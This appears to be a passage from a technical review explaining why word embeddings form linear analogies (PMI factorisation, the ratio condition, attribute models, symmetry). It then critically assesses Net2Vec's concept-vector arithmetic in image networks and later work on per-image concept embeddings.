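Levy and Goldberg worked out where this leads in a second paper from 2014, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. Take one word and one context word, and suppose that training can set their dot product to any value. The pair turns up in the text in proportion to p(w, c), the probability that the two words co-occur, and in the random draws in proportion to k p(w) p(c). The best guess for the probability that the pair is real is therefore

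σ(w · c) = p(w, c) / (p(w, c) + k p(w) p(c)),

and solving for the dot product gives

w · c = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

If "queen" and "crown" co-occur 20 times as often as they would by chance, and k is 5, the dot product of their vectors should be log 4, or about 1.39.

These shifted PMI values form a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Word2vec approximates the table by the dot products of two sets of short vectors. Levy and Goldberg call this implicit factorisation because word2vec never builds the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each embedding compresses a row of 100,000 entries into a few hundred numbers. GloVe also factorises a table, but of log co-occurrence counts, with an adjustable constant for each word.

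If four rows form a parallelogram, and the compression preserves sums and differences, the four embeddings also form a parallelogram. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, point out that compression by least squares preserves sums and differences exactly. Word2vec's compression is not linear, so they have to assume that it preserves them approximately. They also regard the shift by log k as a harmful artefact, because the researcher chooses k and it reflects nothing about the words. The shift does not affect analogies, because it cancels in king − man + woman − queen, which has two plus signs and two minus signs.

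### From ratios to parallelograms

Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues, who introduced GloVe in 2014, suggested what the rows need to have in common. Let p(x|king) be the probability of finding the word x near "king". Their condition is that for every context word x in the vocabulary,

p(x|king) / p(x|queen) ≈ p(x|man) / p(x|woman).

If "beard" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it should also be four times as likely near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" may be far more common near the two royal words, but this doesn't matter as long as it is equally common near the male and female words in each pair.

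Treat the condition as exact and take logarithms:

log p(x|king) − log p(x|queen) = log p(x|man) − log p(x|woman).

Since PMI(x, king) = log p(x|king) − log p(x), subtracting log p(x) from all four terms turns them into PMI values:

PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman).

If the factorisation is exact, each PMI value is a dot product with the context vector of x, plus log k. The shifts cancel, which leaves

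c_x · (king − queen − man + woman) = 0

for every x. The vector in brackets is at right angles to every context vector. As long as the context vectors span the whole embedding space, only the zero vector can be, so king − man + woman = queen.

Every step also works in reverse. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) prove in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* that, under exact factorisation, a constant offset and the ratio condition are equivalent. The question about geometry therefore becomes one about text, namely why the ratios should agree for tens of thousands of context words, and how closely they have to agree when the embeddings have only a few hundred entries.

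### Random walks and paraphrases

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues gave the first rigorous account in 2016. They modelled text as generated by a "discourse vector" that moves randomly over a sphere. A word is more likely to appear when its vector is close to the discourse vector. They also assumed that the word vectors are isotropic (spread evenly in all directions). Under these assumptions, the dot product of two word vectors matches their PMI, and small violations of the ratio condition distort the parallelogram only slightly.

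The account's weak point is its assumption of isotropy, that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. David Mimno and Laure Thompson found in 2017 that skip-gram vectors do not. Isotropy would also make all the main directions of the PMI table equally important, but in real text their importance varies widely. Allen and Hospedales add that the account treats a word's two vectors as equal. The PMI table would then have no negative eigenvalues, but tables from typical texts do have them.

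In 2017, Alex Gittens and colleagues based their explanation on paraphrase. By their definition, "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words around "king" follow the same distribution as the words around "man" and "royal" when both are present. To derive vector addition from this, they assumed all words are equally frequent. But word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and most are rare.

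Allen and Hospedales keep the idea of paraphrase and drop the assumption about frequencies. They show that the row for "king" in the PMI table equals the sum of the rows for "man" and "royal" plus three error terms:

row(king) = row(man) + row(royal) + ρ + σ − τ.

For each context word x, the paraphrase error ρ is the logarithm of p(x|king) / p(x|man, royal). It is zero if "king" is a perfect paraphrase of "man" and "royal" together. The other two terms, σ and τ, depend only on "man" and "royal". σ is zero if the two words occur independently given any context word, and τ is zero if they occur independently overall. If the errors are small, "king" is roughly "man" plus "royal". If "queen" is also roughly "woman" plus "royal", subtracting cancels "royal" and leaves king − man ≈ queen − woman.

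This equation is an identity, so it holds for any words, and it explains analogies only if the errors are small. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales give no systematic evidence that they are, and Louis Fournier and Ewan Dunbar replied in 2021 with *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. Even when a sum of embeddings lands on the expected word, that word may not paraphrase the terms of the sum, because a large error can disappear when the compression shortens rows to embeddings.

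### The csPMI theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition on the word pairs themselves. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and show that it determines the distance between the two embeddings:

λ |x − y|² = −csPMI(x, y) + α,

where λ and α are the same for all words. The result follows from expanding |x − y|² into dot products and replacing each dot product with a PMI value. This takes three strong assumptions: the factorisation is exact, every context vector is the same multiple of the matching word vector, and every word has the same probability of occurring near another instance of itself.

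A parallelogram has opposite sides of equal length, so the csPMI should be the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman. Allen and Hospedales object that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version of the theorem therefore also requires the four embeddings to lie in one plane, but that still isn't enough. The pairs (0, 0) to (3, 1) and (1, 1) to (4, 0) lie in one plane and form a figure with equal opposite sides, but their offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1) because the figure crosses itself. The proof from the ratio condition does not depend on this theorem.

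On Wikipedia text, the assumptions hold only roughly. The correlation between negative csPMI and squared distance was 0.50, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. Across the 14 relations in the Google set, analogy accuracy tended to be higher when csPMI varied less between word pairs (correlation −0.70).

### Parallel lines from a contrastive loss

*Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) tests how much of word2vec's training is needed to produce linear analogies. Its model only pulls the vectors of co-occurring words together and pushes those of randomly chosen words apart, until the cosine similarity of the co-occurring words exceeds that of the random ones by a set margin. The model trained in about 35 minutes, while skip-gram took 29 hours on the same text. It scored 0.677 on Fournier and colleagues'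 pairing consistency score, which compares true with shuffled pairs, and skip-gram scored 0.675.

In this model, a word's vector points towards the weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, minus the average of all vectors. Offsets therefore depend on differences between probabilities instead of ratios. Ri and colleagues prove that if there is a number ζ such that, for every context word x,

p(x|a) − p(x|b) = ζ × [p(x|c) − p(x|d)],

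then the offset between a and b is ζ times the offset between c and d. With ζ = 1 the four words form a parallelogram. With any other value the offsets are parallel but differ in length, so the figure is a trapezoid.

To test this, they computed the differences from raw counts for analogies in BATS, a test set with 40 relations. Only 984 analogies had a cosine of at least 0.9 between the two sets of differences. For the 210 of these with ζ within 5% of 1, the word nearest to the predicted fourth corner was correct 65% of the time, compared with 27% for BATS as a whole. The counts can therefore be used to identify in advance some of the analogies that will form parallelograms, but this doesn't explain why the counts line up.

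### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed answer. It describes each word by d attributes with two values each, such as royal or common, male or female, and noun or adjective. The inspiration is psychological research in which people describe words by listing features. The central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others.

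In the model, the ratio of two words' co-occurrence rate to chance is the product of one factor per attribute. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common, and the factor is 1 + s if the two words share a value and 1 − s if they differ. Here s is between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the attribute's signal. In the general version, sharing the rarer value raises co-occurrence more than sharing the more common one.

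Take two attributes, royal and male, with a signal of 0.5 each. Sharing a value contributes a factor of 1.5, and differing contributes 0.5. "King" and "queen" are both royal but differ in sex, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. "King" and "woman" differ in both attributes, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The full table is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
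| queen | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| man | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| woman | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The ratio condition now holds. Dividing the "king" row by the "queen" row cancels the royal factor and gives 3 for male context words and 1/3 for female ones. Dividing the "man" row by the "woman" row gives the same numbers.

After taking logarithms, the entries 2.25, 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.81, −0.29 and −1.39. In the first column, king − man + woman is 0.81 + 0.29 − 1.39 = −0.29, which is the entry for "queen". The other three columns also match exactly. Without logarithms, the same calculation gives (1.75, 1.25, −0.75, 1.75), while the row for "queen" is (0.75, 2.25, 0.25, 0.75). Every entry is off by 1, and the third is negative, which is impossible for a co-occurrence ratio.

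The logarithm makes the analogy exact because it turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. Each row of the table is then a constant row plus one contribution per attribute, an additive factorisation. Korchinski and colleagues show that this holds for any number of attributes and any signal strengths, including when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that models such as word2vec learn from 2(r − 1) / (r + 1), where r is the co-occurrence ratio. This is nearly log r when r is near 1. With this quantity, king − man + woman in the royal-and-male example differs from each entry for "queen" by 0.14.

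The example does not satisfy the condition from the contrastive account. The difference between the "king" and "queen" rows is (1.5, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5), and between "man" and "woman" it is (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −1.5). The first is three times the second for royal context words and one third of it for common ones, so no single ζ works. Attributes that multiply produce constant ratios, not proportional differences, so the two theories require different patterns in the text.

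### The number of dimensions

Real embeddings are much shorter than the rows of the table, so it matters what the compression keeps. Korchinski and colleagues decompose the table into eigenvectors, patterns that assign a value to every word. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much the pattern contributes to the table. An embedding with K entries uses the K patterns with the largest eigenvalues. For the raw royal-and-male table there are four patterns, with eigenvalues 4, 2, 2 and 1, and they give these embeddings:

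| Word | Constant | Royal | Male | Royal × male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| queen | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.5 |
| man | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| woman | 1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.5 |

With two entries, the embedding contains only the constant and one attribute. If that attribute is royal, "king" and "queen" have the same vector. With three entries, the parallelogram is exact, although it is not in the raw rows. The fourth entry, an interaction term, breaks the parallelogram because its value is 1.5 for king − man + woman but −0.5 for "queen". The term is large enough that king − man + woman lies closer to "king" and "woman" (distance 1.73 from each) than to "queen" (distance 2).

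The log table has no such pattern, because each row is just the sum of a constant and one contribution per attribute.

With the raw table, an embedding can include every attribute and leave out the interactions only if all the attributes have similar signals. An interaction's eigenvalue is proportional to the product of the signals involved. If royal has a signal of 0.9, male 0.8 and plural 0.3, the interaction of royal and male has a strength of 0.72 and enters the embedding before plural does. In simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength, Korchinski and colleagues found that the log table solved every analogy once the embedding had at least eight entries, while accuracy with the raw table declined as entries were added.

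### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built embeddings from the co-occurrences of 10,000 words in Wikipedia and scored them on the Google set. As the model predicts, embeddings from the log table scored higher than those from the raw table. Their accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and then levelled off, and some relations needed more dimensions than others. The eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table also vary widely, as they would if attributes differed in strength. These results test the model's predictions about logarithms and dimensions, but they are weaker evidence that offsets are constant, because the analogy test can succeed without constant offsets.

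The model as first stated is unrealistic because it has no noise and requires a word for every combination of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues show that they can relax both assumptions. If there are N words, the eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to N, but those of random noise grow only in proportion to the square root of N, so the attributes stand out in a large vocabulary. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they deleted 85% of the 4,096 possible words at random and added noise. Analogies among the remaining words still held very well once the embeddings had at least 12 entries.

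The argument about noise may also help explain why measured offsets are only partly parallel, even for inflections. In the model, their shared part comes from the attributes, and the rest would come from whatever else is particular to a word's contexts.

### Removing the analogy's own word pairs

Analogies based on offsets like the one from "king" to "queen" don't seem to depend on how often the two words occur together. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair, for all the pairs in a relation, and the analogies still held.

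Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Wikipedia table, setting the PMI of the pairs to zero, as if they co-occurred at chance. Accuracy barely fell. In the model, this is because these entries are a tiny part of the table. Eight attributes give 256 words and 65,536 entries, and removing all the pairs that differ only in sex changes 256 entries. The sex of "queen" also affects how often it occurs near "actress", "her" and every other word with a male or female meaning, and these entries remain. In the four-word example, removing king–queen and man–woman would change a quarter of the table, and the analogy would no longer be exact.

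This result is hard to reconcile with the csPMI theorem, in which the length of an offset depends on how often the two words co-occur. If they never do, their csPMI is minus infinity and the offset would have to be infinitely long. Real embeddings avoid this because they have too few entries to reproduce the table exactly, so the compression fills in missing table entries from the pattern of the rest. Assuming exact factorisation therefore leaves out a process that matters for explaining linear analogies.

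### Attributes with more than two values

Several of the same researchers have extended the theory to the many properties of words that are not binary. Karkada and colleagues studied months. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. The eigenvectors of a table of such co-occurrences are waves, and the leading pair places the months on a circle. Moving one month forward is then a rotation, so the offset from January to February on that circle is the exact opposite of the offset from July to August.

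The circle of months also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words. In embeddings with 1,000 entries, the months were still in the right order, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" supplied the missing information. The same approach explains why a linear probe can read the year from the embeddings of historical dates, even though these lie on a curve. This is another case in which linear readout works without constant offsets.

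*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies "is a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. Nava and Wyart assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree. They prove that the leading eigenvectors then separate large branches first, such as plants from animals, and smaller ones later, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, a small language model. A parallelogram needs a complete grid of combinations, which a tree lacks because the distinction between birds and fish does not apply to plants.

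*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) generalises the work on months to any symmetry of the co-occurrence table. One test uses the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, whose co-occurrences stay roughly the same when all the chords shift in pitch or when major and minor are swapped in a certain way. The chords' predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with their embeddings.

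Their theorem also clarifies what the attribute model adds. When both values of every attribute are equally common, swapping "male" and "female" in all words leaves the table unchanged. This symmetry determines that the only possible patterns are the constant, the attributes and the products of attributes, but it doesn't determine their sizes. Offsets are constant only if the products are zero, which in the model follows from independence together with the logarithm.

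Parallelograms can also arise without text. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four people, one for each combination of writing or not writing and being published or not. If the space has only as many dimensions as it needs for an exact linear readout of both properties, the four people's vectors must form a parallelogram. Because trained embeddings are inexact, the paper does not use this result to explain word analogies, which it attributes to co-occurrence statistics.

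### When linear analogies should fail

The attribute model predicts that linear analogies fail where attributes interact. "Consort" is much more common near "queen" than near "king", because of the title "queen consort", but it is not comparably more common near "woman" than near "man". The ratio condition therefore fails for this context word, whatever signals we choose for royal and male. A few such words have little effect on the offset when the vocabulary is large. But if the effect of one attribute on most context words depends on another attribute, the offset is no longer constant.

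Korchinski et al. and Ethayarajh et al. both point out that words with several meanings cause a related problem. If half the uses of "queen" were about bees, "throne" would appear near it about half as often as it would if "queen" had only its royal meaning, and "hive" would appear far more often. The probabilities for a word with two meanings are an average of those for each meaning, and the logarithm of an average is not a sum of attribute terms. Ethayarajh et al. expect the analogy "open is to closed as high is to low" to fail because all four words have many meanings.

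Analogies with rare words should also tend to fail, because a few chance co-occurrences can distort those words' rows. Ethayarajh and colleagues' embeddings solved 95.4% of the analogies about common capitals but only 9.2% of those about currencies. They attribute this difference to rarity. A capital and its country typically co-occurred 3,436 times in their text, and a currency and its country 19 times. But the deletion experiments suggest that co-occurrence within the pair matters little. Adjectives and their adverbs co-occurred only 46 times, yet the embeddings solved 50% of those analogies. A better explanation may be that many currency names are rare everywhere, or that several countries share the name "dollar" or "peso", since adding the same offset to two different country embeddings can't give the same word's embedding.

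An embedding that is too short leaves out weaker attributes, so analogies that depend on them become impossible. An embedding that is too long can also cause analogies to fail, because it includes patterns that are mostly noise. In the model with noise, analogies fail when the number of entries in the embedding is roughly the square root of the number of words divided by the size of the noise.

Missing words are harmless in the simulations because Korchinski and colleagues deleted words at random, but the gaps in real languages follow patterns. English has separate words for male and female royalty and relatives, but not for male and female plumbers or bridges. When whole blocks of attribute combinations are missing, two attributes can become correlated across the vocabulary, and the leading eigenvectors may mix them.

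Some relations, such as synonymy, involve no shared attribute. Nothing that distinguishes "sofa" from "couch" also distinguishes "big" from "large", so the theory predicts no common offset. This agrees with Fournier and colleagues' finding that offsets for relations of word meaning are hardly parallel. The theory covers only embeddings whose training amounts to factorising co-occurrence statistics, so it leaves open whether anything comparable holds for a network that learns to classify photographs.

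## Concept vectors in convolutional networks and the Net2Vec sums

The best-known evidence of concept arithmetic in networks that classify photographs is a set of four sums that Fong and Vedaldi published in 2018. The name of their method, Net2Vec, resembles word2vec, but its vectors are the weights of linear probes fitted to an already trained network.

### From single filters to weighted combinations

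Net2Vec builds on Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 to find out which concepts individual filters detect. The method needs images in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections of such images into one dataset, BRODEN, with labels for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.

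For each filter, Network Dissection finds the value that the filter's activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It marks the regions of every image where the activation is above this threshold and compares them with people's labels. Agreement is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both mark divided by the area that either marks. If a filter marks 40 pixels, the concept covers 30, and 20 pixels are in both, the IoU is 20/50, or 0.4. Network Dissection uses a low cutoff, counting a filter as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

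Concept arithmetic cannot work if each concept is matched to one filter, because each concept's vector then has a single nonzero entry. Any two concepts have either the same vector or vectors at right angles, so the concept nearest to a sum can only be one of the concepts added or one that shares a filter with them.

Net2Vec starts from the same thresholded activations but combines all the filters in a layer. The four sums come from conv5, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 filters and a 13 by 13 grid of positions. For each concept, Net2Vec learns one weight per filter, so that at every position

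m = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₅₆a₂₅₆)

is close to 1 if the position shows the concept and close to 0 if it doesn't. Here aₖ is the thresholded activation of filter k, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The weights are the same at all positions. Training adjusts them to increase the average of

α m c + (1 − α)(1 − m)(1 − c),

where c is 1 at positions that show the concept and 0 elsewhere. The constant α is 1 minus the average fraction of an image that the concept covers. For a concept that covers 1% of an image, α is 0.99, so a position that shows the concept counts 99 times as much as a background position. Without this correction, a probe could do well on a small object by marking nothing at all.

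Finally, Net2Vec divides each concept's weight vector by its length, giving a unit vector with 256 entries. Fong and Vedaldi did this for the 682 concepts that had pixel labels. They also trained a second set of probes, for 1,189 concepts including scenes and textures, to detect whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image. The sums use the first set, the segmentation vectors.

### Concepts are spread over many filters

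In conv5, the learned combination matched or beat the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts on segmentation and 88.1% on classification. It did worse on the rest, even though a combination can put all its weight on one filter. In *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, Fong and Vedaldi trace most of the segmentation losses to concepts that cover about 1% of an image, which is less than two of the 169 positions in conv5, and others to concepts with too few training images. On classification, almost all the concepts for which the combination did worse had fewer than 100 examples.

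When Fong and Vedaldi limited each classification probe to its most important filters, accuracy stopped improving at about 40 to 50 filters. For segmentation, probes for airplanes and sofas benefited from more filters, while those for birds and cows did best with a few.

A single filter can also respond to several concepts. The supplement lists 13 filters in conv5 that each reach an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept. One has an IoU of about 0.2 each for horses, sheep and cows, so a probe for horses needs other filters to distinguish them from cows. Another responds to pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums, and a third to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley.

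The finding that concepts are spread over filters also holds in newer networks. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, compared three kinds of concept vector in six image classifiers and object detectors. Vectors with one nonzero weight segmented concepts worst, vectors with 16 did better, and full Net2Vec vectors did best.

Shared filters are enough to give related concepts similar vectors. If the probes for horse and cow both put a large weight on the same filter, the cosine similarity between their weight vectors will tend to be high, whether or not any offset between concepts is constant.

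### Neighbours, clusters and distances

Related concepts have similar vectors. The nearest neighbours that Fong and Vedaldi report for individual concepts have cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9. They also sorted the vectors into clusters, 50 for segmentation and 75 for classification, and many of the clusters make sense. One segmentation cluster contains dog, cat, horse, sheep and cow, along with ear, muzzle, tail and fur. Another contains person, leg, arm, hand and foot, but also towel and figurine.

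Which concepts have similar vectors depends on the task the probe learned. Among the segmentation vectors, sky clusters with blue, white and cloud, which look like it, but among the classification vectors it clusters with tree, building, grass, ground, pole and fence, which appear in the same photographs. A probe that only detects whether a photograph contains sky can use evidence from anywhere in the image, such as grass. The supplement reports a similar effect for animals. In a two-dimensional map of the classification vectors, outdoor animals such as sheep and cows are far from cats and dogs, while the segmentation vectors group all the animals together.

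Fong and Vedaldi also compared their vectors with two representations that do not come from images, WordNet and word2vec. According to the supplement, each concept's WordNet vector has 1,664 entries, which mark the nodes on the concept's path through WordNet's tree of nouns. They trained word2vec on the first 100 megabytes of English Wikipedia to produce embeddings with 100 entries. They found 501 concepts with vectors of all three kinds.

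Vectors with 256, 1,664 and 100 entries cannot be compared directly, but the distances between concepts within each space can. For unit vectors, perfect agreement between two spaces would be strong evidence for shared arithmetic, because the cosine between a concept and a sum depends only on the cosines between the individual concepts, so every sum would have the same answer in both spaces. Partial agreement would be much weaker evidence, because it could arise just from animals being near other animals and furniture near other furniture.

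### The four sums

Fong and Vedaldi report these results:

| Sum | Top answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky | 0.17 |
| grass − green | earth | 0.22 |
| tree − wood | plant | 0.36 |
| person − torso | foot | 0.12 |

Only the first has the form of a word analogy, "green is to grass as blue is to sky". The others subtract one concept from another, and a sensible answer to these is weaker evidence because it isn't obvious beforehand what the answer should be, and many would look right. For tree − wood, "leaves" would have been at least as good an answer as "plant", and for person − torso, "head" or "arm" would have been as good as "foot".

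The four sums are also chosen examples. The word-analogy tests used questions with fixed answers, so failures lowered the score. Net2Vec has no such benchmark for its sums, and it does not report how many, if any, failed or compare them with a simpler rule.

Fong and Vedaldi do not explain in the supplement how they computed the scores or whether they excluded the inputs from the possible answers. If the scores are cosines, as they are for the neighbours, we can work out the second point from the first. For unit vectors, the cosine between "tree" and tree − wood is

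√((1 − r) / 2),

where r is the cosine between "tree" and "wood". If the two are unrelated, r is 0 and "tree" scores 0.71, about twice as much as "plant". "Plant" could only come first if r were above 0.74. By the same calculation, the cosine between "grass" and "green" would have to be above 0.90, and between "person" and "torso" above 0.97. These are implausibly high when even close neighbours have cosines of 0.7 to 0.9. Fong and Vedaldi almost certainly excluded the inputs, as researchers do in word-analogy tests.

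The scores are low. A cosine of 0.36 is an angle of 69 degrees and a cosine of 0.12 is an angle of 83 degrees, so all four sums are closer to perpendicular to their answers than to aligned with them. The arithmetic explains only part of the gap between these scores and the neighbours' cosines. Subtracting an unrelated unit vector lengthens the result and multiplies every cosine with the first vector by 0.71. With three unrelated vectors, the factor is 0.58. A concept with a cosine of 0.8 to "blue" and no relation to "grass" or "green" would therefore score 0.46 for grass + blue − green, but "sky" scored 0.17.

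### What random vectors would score

Random vectors provide a rough baseline, though Fong and Vedaldi did not use it. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. But the search for the nearest concept covers 682 candidates, and the closest of 682 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.2 with any given direction.

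By this measure, random vectors would match or beat the score for "foot" almost every time, for "sky" nearly nine times in ten, and for "earth" about one time in eight. Only the score for "plant", 0.36, is well above what random vectors would be likely to reach.

Real concept vectors are not random, however, so this comparison could be too lenient or too harsh. Many concepts may rely on the same groups of filters. If the 682 vectors therefore vary mostly within 64 of the 256 dimensions, the best random match within those dimensions would be about 0.38, higher than any of the four scores. A more realistic baseline would come from adding and subtracting randomly chosen concept vectors, such as stove + purple − bridge, and recording the top score each time.

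The yardstick also doesn't account for which concept is nearest. A random direction would have "sky" as its nearest concept once in 682 times. Even if ten concepts would look sensible for each sum, it would take about 270 random directions to collect four good examples. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the sensible answers, despite the low scores. A more serious alternative is that each answer is just similar to one of the inputs.

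### Is the subtraction doing anything?

In all four cases, the answer is in the same segmentation cluster as one of the added concepts. Fong and Vedaldi list "sky" in a cluster of seven concepts with "blue", "foot" in a cluster of ten with "person", "plant" in a cluster of 16 with "tree", and "earth" in a cluster of 30 with "grass". They whitened the vectors before clustering, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, so two concepts in the same cluster do not necessarily have a high cosine in the original space. Still, the clusters suggest that a rule ignoring the subtraction, much like Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline for words, could have produced similar answers.

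The top answer to tree − wood is "plant", but to interpret it we would need to know how similar the concepts near "tree" are to "wood". As in Levy and Goldberg's version of the additive rule, the top answer is the concept x with the highest value of cos(x, tree) − cos(x, wood). If the candidates near "tree" are all about equally similar to "wood", subtracting "wood" does not change their order, and the top answer is the nearest neighbour of "tree". This is plausible because "plant", "bush", "hedge" and "brush" are all in the cluster with "tree", while "wood" is in a cluster of four with "brown", "orange" and "counter". The probe for "wood" seems to detect brown surfaces such as countertops. If so, subtracting its weights from those for "tree" does not meaningfully remove the trunk, and "plant" comes first because plants look like trees.

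The same could be true of grass + blue − green. If the three inputs are roughly at right angles, a concept with a cosine of only 0.29 to "blue", and no relation to "grass" or "green", would have a cosine of 0.17 to the sum, the same as "sky" has. "Blue" alone would then approximate "sky" better than the sum does.

The strongest candidate for useful subtraction is grass − green. The cluster with "grass" contains ground surfaces of various colours, including field, sidewalk, path, sand, snow and earth. A field is usually green and bare earth is not. If "field" is closer than "earth" to "grass", but "earth" becomes the closer of the two when we subtract "green", then subtraction has removed the colour and kept the idea of ground. Printing the neighbours of "grass" next to those of grass − green would be enough to check this.

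For person − torso, the subtraction must matter more, because the two concepts are in the same cluster and their vectors are probably similar. If their cosine is 0.8, the offset between them has a length of only 0.63, and a score of 0.12 means that the cosine of "foot" with "person" is 0.08 higher than with "torso". A difference this small may not survive retraining. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that Net2Vec's training objective is not convex, so training can get stuck at suboptimal weights, and the result can depend on the starting weights. Refitting the probes from several starting points would show whether "foot" stays first.

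### How later papers used the sums

Later work has treated the sums as an established finding. Schwalbe extends the king and queen result to vision networks, citing work by Fong and Vedaldi and by Kim and colleagues as evidence. Mikriukov and colleagues write that convolutional networks "do express concepts as a combination of other concepts" and attribute their example, tree ≈ wood + green, to Net2Vec.

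The sum wood + green is not one of the four. The closest is tree − wood ≈ plant, but rearranging it would give wood + plant, not wood + green, and even that rearrangement isn't valid. "Plant" was the nearest concept to tree − wood, at an angle of about 69 degrees. This doesn't make "tree" the nearest concept to wood + plant, because both the candidates and the vector they are compared with are different. Mikriukov and colleagues add a second example, cat ≈ fluffy − sofa − dog, to explain how a concept's vector might depend on its surroundings, but they give no score for it.

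Nobody seems to have published a systematic analogy benchmark for concept vectors of this kind, although BRODEN has the labels for a small one. Its labels include five pairs of a thing and its typical colour: grass and green, sky and blue, snow and white, road and grey, and wood and brown. These pairs give 20 questions, such as whether grass − green + white is closest to "snow", and pairs of parts and wholes would supply more.

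A benchmark like this would need the same controls as the word tests. "Road" is in a cluster with "grey" and "wood" is in a cluster with "brown", so a program could get these right by returning a neighbour of the colour. "Snow" is in a cluster with "grass", so a program could answer the question about white by returning a neighbour of "grass". Shuffling the pairs, as Fournier and colleagues did for words, would show whether the offset from green to grass is closer to the offset from blue to sky than to the offset from blue to snow. A positive result would still not explain why adding the weights of separately trained probes should work.

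### Is one vector per concept enough?

All of these sums also assume that a single vector can represent "sky" or "grass". Mikriukov and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping most of Net2Vec's training procedure but fitting a separate vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), to each image. The LoCE for a car is the set of filter weights that best separates the car from the rest of the image. If one vector were enough for all cars, their LoCEs should form a single compact group, separate from the groups for other concepts.

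They fitted LoCEs for 19 categories covering people, vehicles and animals in photographs from the MS COCO dataset. Three of their six networks were convolutional and the other three used transformers. In both object detectors, cars split into nearby, middle-distance and distant groups. The four classifiers had only the first two groups, perhaps because their training images mostly show objects close up. People were grouped partly by activity, such as tennis, skiing or surfing.

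Different concepts also overlapped. Mikriukov and colleagues merged similar LoCEs step by step into larger groups, then used the concept labels to choose about 18 clusters. They accepted a group as a cluster if more than 80% of it was one concept, or if it held less than 5% of the samples. Even so, only 26% to 47% of the LoCEs matched the most common concept in their cluster, depending on the convolutional network and layer. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with simpler scenes, the range was 25% to 60%. The clusters mixed trucks with cars and buses, partly because the labels were inconsistent and partly because the word "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

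The spread of LoCEs overstates how much the concept varies inside the network, because each LoCE depends on the background as well as the object. Suppose one filter responds to soft textures and another to pointed shapes, and a cat activates both. On a soft sofa, the texture filter is active everywhere, so the probe relies on the shape filter. Among spiky plants, it relies on the texture filter. The LoCEs for the two photographs could be almost at right angles even though the activations for the cat are identical. Mikriukov and colleagues intended this sensitivity to context, which lets them search for images of, say, cats next to monitors. But it means a cluster of LoCEs can reflect a type of background rather than a type of cat.

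A vector fitted to one image is also less stable. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value reduced the cosine similarity (computed after subtracting the mean) between the LoCEs for the clean and noisy versions of an image to between 0.58 and 0.71 in the convolutional networks. Instability of this kind probably explains some of the spread between LoCEs for different photographs of the same concept.

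A single vector works fairly well for finding a concept in new images. The average of all the LoCEs for a concept segmented images less accurately than the Net2Vec vector, which was trained on all the images together. Averages of the LoCEs within each cluster did only about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better, even though the comparison used the best-matching cluster. Splitting a concept into several vectors therefore gained little accuracy, but it revealed differences that a single vector does not show.

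In 2022 Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed representing a concept as a region of activation space instead of a single vector. A region can have several separate parts, so it can capture both near and distant cars, but there is no obvious way to add "blue" to it and subtract "green".

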